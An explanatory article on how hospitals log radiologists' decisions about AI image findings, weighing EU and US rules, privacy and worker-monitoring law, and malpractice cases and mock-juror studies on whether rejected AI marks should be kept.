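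For monitoring, the societies suggest an "analysis of concordance or discordance" between the radiologist's report and the AI output. The radiologist doesn't have to click anything for this comparison, but the societies note that it may not work for measurements that people cannot easily reproduce, or for risk scores that only later events can confirm.

The statement is less clear about how often to check performance. One passage calls for a yearly re-evaluation of each program's performance, and another for a yearly re-evaluation of the *need* to assess it. A department could meet the second in a short meeting, without assessing performance.

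Brady and colleagues wrote that they knew of no specific requirement for manufacturers to monitor AI performance over time. The general duties in Europe's Medical Device Regulation already applied by then, but they do not specify how to measure whether an AI program is getting worse.

The Royal College of Radiologists, which sets standards in the UK, covers logging in separate documents. Its 2021 standards, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, require AI findings to reach both the PACS and the radiology information system (RIS), the database that manages appointments, worklists and reports. The RIS should store the name of each abnormality so radiologists can sort their worklists by it. The standards do not cover storing the radiologist's response.

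The College also requires the AI platform to notify the RIS when it has finished analysing a scan, and to send a list of the abnormalities it looked for. Keeping both on file would make an audit trail much easier to interpret. If an X-ray had no AI marks, a reviewer could tell whether the program had analysed it and for which abnormalities.

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, would update these standards. It adds that AI tools connected to the RIS should have "auditability", but does not define the term or mention radiologists' agreement or disagreement with the AI. Both the current standards and the draft leave medicolegal responsibility for the interpretation with the radiologist.

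The draft is looser than the standards it would replace on one point, the use of screenshots with the AI marks burned in. The 2021 text ruled them out, whereas the draft calls them "currently acceptable" while preferring structured reports. Accepting screenshots may be realistic given what vendors supply, but it would make for poorer records, because AIRA treats a screenshot with five marks as a single finding.

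The draft also recommends hiding AI results from trainees until they have formed their own interpretation. Saving that first interpretation would create a record of a reading made without AI. For everyone else, both versions call for the AI analysis to be ready before the radiologist starts, which makes an unaided reading less likely.

The College's monitoring guidance, published in March 2026, addresses disagreement most directly, saying that departments should "track AI–human disagreement rates and assess clinical impact". In one example, the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases. The guidance suggests finding disagreements by comparing reports with AI results, so it requires a periodic count rather than a log of each decision. It also warns that the audit trail may come from the company that runs the AI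 platform rather than the program's maker, so a department should settle who is responsible for it before it needs the data.

In the United States, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in spring 2026 (*American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters*, 2026). Under the College's usual schedule, it would have taken effect on 1 October. The College advises practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and "any concordance/discordance with their interpretation", and adds that some states may require them to report the output. It says practices "may" monitor how often radiologists override AI results.

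The College is firmer about access. It says practices should extend their access logs from people to AI tools, recording the data the tools open, and that someone should be able to audit those logs. It leaves the retention of AI results to each practice's policy.

However, the College also advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless a radiologist has incorporated them into the normal reporting workflow. This keeps unchecked findings out of the patient's record, but a practice that read the advice strictly might delete every rejected box, leaving no evidence of what the radiologist rejected. A practice could avoid this by treating the rejection as part of the workflow and keeping the original output but hiding it, as AIRA does.

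None of this is binding law. The College states that its practice parameters are educational tools and cautions against using them in litigation. A court may still find them informative. The document cites an Arizona judge who said such guidelines can help determine what care a patient was owed.

### One rejected box under each rule

Dr A rejected a box that the program had drawn around a blood vessel. The table shows what each set of rules would require someone to keep if nobody was harmed. The AI Act row assumes a program first sold after August 2028.

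| Rule | The AI's box | Dr A's rejection | The reason | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, as an event in the system's log | Not expressly | No | Six months |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Only if someone complains | Only if it is part of the complaint | Only if it is part of the complaint | Ten years after the last sale, for the manufacturer's technical documentation |
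| HIPAA | No, only activity such as opening a file | No | No | Six years for required documentation, which may not include raw logs |
| FDA incident reporting | No | No | No | None without a reportable event |
| UK software inventory | No, only the program and its current version | No | No | None for single findings |
| Multi-society statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes, as "feedback" | Not specified | None |
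| UK integration standards, 2021 | Yes, in the PACS and RIS | No | No | None |
| American practice parameter, 2026 | Depends on local policy | Practices should consider reporting disagreement | No | Depends on local policy |

A hospital could meet the requirements in all five legal rows and still be unable to show that Dr A had looked at the box. Rules on medical records usually require hospitals to keep the signed report for years, but this doesn't solve the problem because a report seldom mentions a vessel that the software mistook for a nodule.

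None of the laws or standards in the table requires radiologists to record why they accepted or rejected an AI finding. Among the standards, only the multi-society statement could plausibly cover reasons, if "feedback" includes comments. A hospital that wants reasons on file will have to adopt its own rule and set aside some of its radiologists' reading time for recording them.

### A log about patients and staff

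Each entry in the assessment record contains health information about a patient and shows how a named radiologist performed at a particular minute. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers both people's data. It requires the hospital to collect personal data for specified purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, and delete it when it is no longer necessary.

These principles conflict with keeping everything in case it proves useful, and the AI Act does not override them. Its six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the Omnibus confirms that data protection law continues to apply. A hospital therefore needs a reason for each kind of log and each retention period. Following up missed cancers could justify keeping adjudications for several years, but keeping every movement of Dr A's pointer for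 that long is much harder to justify.

Privacy law can also require logs. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse suspected that colleagues had read her patient record at the hospital where she worked. She could not prove it because the system showed only the five most recent consultations and identified them by department instead of by person. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her private life.

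Patients may have a right to see part of the log. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people can learn when and why someone consulted their data. They generally have no right to the names of the employees who did so, unless they need them to exercise their rights effectively. A hospital would have to apply the same rule to its access log. The right to see assessment records is less settled, because those records concern a judgement about the patient's own scan.

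For radiologists, the main risk is that a log kept for safety will be used to measure their performance. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives, but not to get their agreement, before using a high-risk system at work. Member states may keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers, under a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and some countries do go further. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would normally include a viewer that logs each radiologist's decisions.

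A hospital that used AI to rate radiologists from these logs could create a second high-risk system, because the AI Act lists AI for monitoring and evaluating workers as a high-risk use. The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for medical devices. Counting rejections in a spreadsheet would not be AI, but a program that learned to predict which radiologists were careless probably would be.

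HIPAA gives American radiologists no comparable protection, because it covers information about patients. The American College of Radiology's practice parameter does not limit what else practices may do with the data they collect on overrides.

Hospitals can reduce the conflict by separating the logs. Dr A's name could stay in the assessment record, which someone may need for the patient's care, while monthly statistics use a code that only one or two people can link to a name. The hospital could delete the interaction log after a few months unless a case is under review. It could also write down who may look up an individual radiologist's decisions and for what purpose, and record each lookup in the access log.

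## What happens to the record when a patient is harmed?

An American patient who sues over a missed diagnosis can often obtain the hospital's electronic logs. Lawyers have used records of how long a radiologist spent on a scan to press for large settlements and verdicts, although published accounts of those cases do not mention AI findings. In experiments, mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed an abnormality that AI had flagged. They were more lenient if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI result. In one of two scenarios, jurors were also more lenient if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

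### What a malpractice claim has to prove

To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that American and German courts both require this. A doctor breaches the duty by failing to do roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, jurors usually decide whether that happened after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the question.

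Careful radiologists also miss things, so a miss does not prove a breach of duty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how hard it is to explain this to jurors, because an abnormality looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Radiologists can normally answer that nobody had pointed it out when they read the scan, but they can't say this if the record includes an AI box around the abnormality.

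A logged rejection goes further, because it suggests that the radiologist considered the spot and dismissed it. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes an appeal over a missed CT finding, after a jury had found the radiologist's care imperfect but reasonable. The judges noted that nobody had suggested the radiologist "chose not to report any abnormality that he in fact had observed". If the viewer had stored a rejected box at that spot, the patient's lawyer could have suggested that. The radiologist could have replied that he had judged the spot harmless rather than concealed it, but he would then have had to defend that judgement.

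The patient must also prove causation. In cancer cases, this often means showing that the disease reached a more advanced stage because of the delay, according to *Medical malpractice verdict*. Stored AI output could help either side. If the program measured a nodule at 7 mm in January, experts could use that starting size to estimate how much the delay mattered.

### How logs reach a court

Before a trial, each side gathers evidence from the other through discovery, which includes questioning witnesses under oath (ACR). In 2019, a New York appeal court ordered a hospital to give its access log to a patient who had lost a leg after surgery (*Vargas v. Lee*, described in Leddy, 2019). A federal judge in Kentucky had gone further in 2017 and let the patient's side inspect the hospital's record system on site (Bricker Graydon, *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records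 in malpractice case*).

New York courts do not automatically grant requests for these logs. In *Banker v Scherl* (2025), a New York Supreme Court judge required the patient to show "beyond mere conjecture" that the logs held relevant information that other sources could not supply. The patient pointed to gaps in his records, conflicting dates, and a scan report that described a woman. The judge ordered the hospital to produce the logs.

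A patient who wants to know what happened to an AI finding could probably pass this test easily. The signed report seldom mentions a rejected finding, and a radiologist who has read thousands of scans since is unlikely to remember it, so the log may be the only source.

Hospitals would also have trouble denying that the log exists. If a hospital says there is no log, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, advises its members to identify the software and get its manual, which will explain how to access the logs.

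A usable copy of the record can be hard to get. In *Peck v Chung* (New York Supreme Court, 2026), a doctor's lawyers produced three logs as PDF files. One was 192 pages of what looked like random characters, and some time stamps were missing. The patient's expert alleged deliberate manipulation. The lawyers replied that a paralegal had only converted the files they received from CureMD, which supplied the doctor's record software. Under the licence, CureMD owned the files its program generated, and the doctor had tried and failed to get them directly.

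The judge accepted that the doctor did not control these records, ordered the lawyers to forward the unconverted files, and set a deadline for CureMD to answer a subpoena. The patient had to pay the company's costs. If a hospital's AI vendor holds the logs, its radiologists could likewise be unable to produce evidence in their own defence. The hospital can avoid this by securing a contractual right to export logs in their original format with all time stamps.

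### Half a second per image

The best-known radiology case of this kind involved a 64-year-old man in Florida who took blood thinners and hit his head on a filing cabinet. According to ACR Bulletin (2020), the radiologist reported a bruise on the scalp but allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull, and the patient died. The patient's lawyer subpoenaed a record of the radiologist's keystrokes in the PACS, which showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images. The lawyer described this as half a second per image, and the original parties settled for $2 million.

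In 2025, a Georgia jury awarded $15.5 million over a neck injury that a remote radiologist had missed. Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice* reports that an audit showed the radiologist read two CT scans in about five minutes. The patient's lawyer compared this with a New Zealand study in which the average was over 15 minutes. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2024) describes a $2 million settlement in 2023 in the case of a radiologist who spent less than two minutes on ultrasound images of an arm that surgeons later amputated.

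These times are weaker evidence than they seem. According to ACR Bulletin, radiologists scroll through a CT scan like a film, so the time spent on each image means little, and there is no standard for how long a reading should take. However, a study of five radiologists found that they made more major misses when they read faster than usual. In Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers*, Sagar Kulkarni and colleagues call keystroke data without context "worse than useless", since jurors have nothing to compare it with and will assume it matters because it was presented in court.

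A viewer that logs how long each AI box was on screen, and how long the pointer rested on it, would add many more timings to the record. If the hospital has no figures for how long ordinary readings take, the patient's lawyer can choose what to compare these timings with. The hospital could prepare by recording typical times for each type of scan, including scans the radiologist read correctly.

None of these accounts mentions AI. Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) say there are few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in radiology. Most claims settle privately, so a case that depended on a rejected AI finding might never become public.

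### What mock jurors decided

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults whether a fictional radiologist had met the duty of care. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. The table shows how many decided against the radiologist.

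| Version of the story | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, participants' support for the defence was 17 percentage points lower in the first scenario and 13.5 points lower in the second. An AI miss did not significantly help the radiologist unless participants also learned how rarely the AI misses findings. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein said that people may think AI is "magic" and may sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

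Telling people that half of the AI's flags are false lowered the share who sided against the radiologist by 24 percentage points in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the share fell by less than six points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people per group.

A 50% error rate among flags is realistic. In the British audit of head scans described earlier, 42% of the AI's flags were false and 1.4% of its negative results were wrong. But a patient's lawyer can also use the 50% figure against the radiologist, by asking why anyone would dismiss a flag after a quick look when half of all flags are real bleeds. The participants did not hear this argument.

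A manufacturer's error rates for its AI may not apply to the hospital where the patient was treated, because disease rates differ between patient populations. The rate at which the hospital's radiologists accepted the AI's findings can't replace them. To estimate the AI's error rates on its own scans, the hospital would need to have had someone re-read a sample of them before the lawsuit.

### Reading before and after the AI

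*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports a second experiment that again used the brain bleed. In the story, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result, and 106 of them (about 75%) decided against the radiologist. The other 140 read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan without AI and then again with it, and 74 of them (53%) decided against the radiologist.

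The 53% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study's version without AI. A first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for overruling a correct flag, although the two figures come from different groups of people. The experiment cannot show whether participants credited the radiologist for forming an independent opinion or for looking twice. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

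Participants assumed that the radiologist had read the image before seeing the AI result. In court, the radiologist would have to prove it, and a provisional reading timestamped before the AI result appeared would be good evidence. Saving this reading first takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to settle for itself.

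A saved first reading could also defeat a radiologist's defence. Suppose Dr A correctly reports a bleed, then changes the report to normal after seeing that the AI has flagged nothing. The log would show that Dr A had the right answer and abandoned it. That would be fair to the patient, but radiologists should know about this risk before they agree to save their first readings.

### How far the experiments carry

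Each participant read a short text alone, without seeing the scan, hearing experts cross-examined or deliberating with other jurors. The radiologist was wrong in every version, and participants did not have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped the patient. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing versions of the story than for predicting verdicts. They may still affect real cases, because lawyers negotiate settlements partly on how they expect a jury to decide. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, who thinks the results could help a hospital decide whether to settle.

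Doctors who advise courts may count it against a colleague for rejecting standard AI advice about as much as lay jurors would. Tacconelli and colleagues gave a written case about a chemotherapy dose to 248 German physicians and to lay adults in Germany and the United States. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated the reasonableness of a colleague who accepted the advice at 6.03 out of 7 and one who rejected it at 5.31. American lay participants gave ratings of 5.45 and 4.74, almost the same gap. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, each group rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

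The American results matched those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), so this pattern seems fairly stable. It may not apply to images, though, because a standard dose exists before the AI recommends it, while a faint shadow usually has no agreed interpretation until someone has read the image.

### When a log helps the radiologist

If a radiologist rejects an AI finding without giving a reason and the rejection proves wrong, the record is mostly evidence against the radiologist. It shows that the AI was right, that the viewer displayed the box, and that the radiologist dismissed it. A short reason written at the time makes the record much less one-sided. For example, "Vessel, continuous on adjacent slices" shows that the radiologist scrolled through the neighbouring images and what they thought they saw, so another expert can check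 whether the mistake was reasonable. But if the same phrase were attached to every rejection that month, it would suggest that the radiologist hadn't looked through those images.

Radiologists can also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, but this can harm their patients. Baird told Penn State that disagreeing is too risky, because a radiologist who disagrees and is wrong will have it used against them. Bernstein expects more defensive medicine, in which doctors order follow-up scans mainly to avoid blame. A department that worked this way would have a legal record that looked excellent, because its radiologists would almost never have overruled a correct flag, but many healthy patients would have had extra scans.

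### Should hospitals keep the boxes that radiologists reject?

Radiologists argued about this with older mammography software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), which also marked images. They ignored most of the marks. Ridley's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* reports a 2013 survey in which 72% of 47 respondents rarely or never archived the marks, and 81% worried that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

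Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich, who ran the survey, wanted hospitals to keep the marks along with the software version. They thought a hospital would struggle to explain in court why it had thrown away information used in a diagnosis. A court might treat this as spoliation, the destruction of evidence, and hold it against the hospital. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who often wrote about the law, recommended discarding the marks and compared them to an informal chat with a colleague, which nobody records. Siegel and Mezrich replied that radiologists bill for CAD but not for informal consultations.

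Hospitals still disagree about whether to save AI results. In *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital explains why the breast imaging team there does not save the output of an AI program for ultrasound. The program may recommend a biopsy without taking into account that the mass has been stable for a year. If the team saved every result, Bahl says, radiologists would need to justify each disagreement in their reports, and patients might be confused. Amy Patel's hospital in Missouri also uses AI for breast ultrasound but saves the results, partly to audit the software.

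The main argument for deleting AI results is that jurors would judge them in hindsight. At the rate estimated earlier for Mayo's implant viewer, a department would reject about 65,000 false boxes a year, and nobody sues over those. But if a radiologist rejects a correct box and the patient sues, the jury will see that box enlarged and on its own, and jurors will find it hard to imagine how it looked among the others. Knowing this may push radiologists to agree with the AI, and the small experiment on keeping and deleting results gave slight evidence of this.

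But deleting the program's output protects radiologists less than it seems to, because the hospital still has the images. Someone could run a newer version of the program on the old scan and find that it marks the cancer. Berlin thought it inconceivable that a judge would allow this. If one did, a radiologist whose own program had marked nothing would have no way to prove it. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh says in Hall's podcast that the algorithms change quickly, and that without the saved output nobody can show what an earlier version found.

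Deleting the record also hurts patients whose cancer went unreported, because they have a strong interest in knowing that the software had marked it and usually have no other way to find out. The hospital loses the chance to learn whether its misses come from the software or from how people respond to it.

On balance, the arguments for keeping rejected findings are stronger, provided the hospital also keeps the correct rejections, because a radiologist would need those 65,000 entries as context in court. Hiding the findings from routine view, as AIRA does, deals with Bahl's worry about confusing patients. A reason such as "stable for a year" takes seconds to record and would be a good defence later. Whichever rule a hospital chooses, it should apply it to every scan from the start, because deleting one patient's results after a complaint would leave it in a far worse position than never having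 kept any.

### What peer review can protect

Some legal systems keep certain discussions of medical errors confidential. New York law protects formal peer review, in which colleagues examine a doctor's work, and the conferences where departments discuss deaths and complications. The idea is that doctors will speak more openly about mistakes if lawyers cannot read the minutes.

In *De La Rosa v New York & Presbyt. Hosp* (2026), a wrongful death case, a New York Supreme Court judge held that the protection does not cover what a witness personally knows about the patient's care, or the existence of general department policies. The judge also ordered the hospital to produce access logs for 37 days of the patient's stay, to show when staff had made entries and whether anyone had changed them after the death.

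A radiologist's decision on an AI finding is part of the patient's care, so a hospital probably could not make the record of it confidential by sending a copy to a committee. A jury can also learn of an entry in software for tracking discrepancies. Carey's *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award* reports that in the Georgia case, the patient's lawyers told jurors that a hospital radiologist had filed a variance report to notify others that the reading had changed.

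A hospital could therefore keep two files. The AI finding, the radiologist's decision and the reason for it would stay in the ordinary record, which the patient and the court can see. Where the law allows a peer-review file, it would hold blind re-reads, comparisons between radiologists and the committee's opinion on whether a rejection was careless. The program's overall error rates are better kept out of the peer-review file, because radiologists may want to use them in their defence. If a re-read finds a real abnormality, the hospital must correct the report and tell the patient, even if the committee's discussion is protected.

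### Responsibility beyond the radiologist

So far, doctors have had little legal basis for blaming the software. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that followed the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Vendors of imaging AI can include the same term in their contracts, and a radiologist employed by the hospital may never see it.

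The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and those who built it. Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted in Bettelheim's article on doctors who disagree with AI, make a similar point about medicine. They say that because people assume that human operators control the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

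This description fits radiologists better in some situations than in others. A radiologist who sees a single box on a clear image can check it and has ample control, but one who receives only a probability has little to check. If triage software leaves an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue, the radiologist may not know there was a decision to overrule.

A radiologist at a company facing federal billing claims issued more than 100,000 reports and often approved, signed and sent CT reports in less than 30 seconds, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The company and its chief executive agreed to pay $2.7 million. The case was about billing, but it shows that timestamps can reveal that a human check was nominal, and that the people who organised the work may have to pay.

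There are good replies to the crumple-zone argument. Hospitals pay radiologists for their expertise in interpreting the whole image, with or without AI, and radiologists can usually take another minute to decide, unlike a pilot in a failing aircraft. Patients also benefit from having one person who is clearly answerable. If radiologists could pass blame to the vendor, some might check less carefully. In Liu and Wu's experiment, the shared-responsibility group was less accurate, which may be a sign of this, though the difference could be due to chance.

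These replies justify holding radiologists responsible for what they could reasonably have checked, but not excusing a hospital that gave them no time to check it or a vendor that knew about a fault and didn't disclose it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for harmful errors by AI that they require doctors to use. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an AMA brief from the same month gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties.

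The AMA represents physicians, who would gain from this, and the other groups' positions also serve their own interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. If each group got part of what it wants, nobody might monitor the systems closely, even though radiologists would still sign the reports.

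### What the trail must contain to share out the blame

An assessment record is mostly about the radiologist, so a court that had only this record would naturally focus on what the radiologist did. To divide responsibility fairly, the court would also need evidence about the software and the working conditions, much of which other people hold.

| Question | Evidence | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
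| What did the AI show at the time? | Original output, software version and alert threshold | Hospital archive or AI vendor |
| Had the radiologist formed an independent opinion? | First reading, saved before the AI result appeared | Viewer |
| What did the radiologist decide, and why? | Decision on that finding, with its own time and a short reason | Viewer or hospital archive |
| How reliable was the AI at this hospital? | Error rates from blind re-reads | Hospital's quality team |
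| Was there a realistic chance to check? | Number of scans and AI findings on that shift, reading targets, rules on using the AI | Hospital management |
| Who already knew about a fault? | Dated error reports, replies and update notices | Hospital and manufacturer |

Suppose that at 14:12 Dr A rejects a box the program drew around a real cancer, and gives no reason. The program had drawn four boxes that day, three of them correct. Most of the responsibility seems to lie with Dr A.

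If instead the program had drawn 180 boxes, nearly all false, and the hospital had ignored two written complaints and raised the reading target, the hospital would bear much of the blame. If the manufacturer had released an update the week before that tripled the number of false boxes, and had told nobody, the manufacturer would bear much of it. The assessment record would be the same in all three cases, showing one box that Dr A rejected at 14:12.
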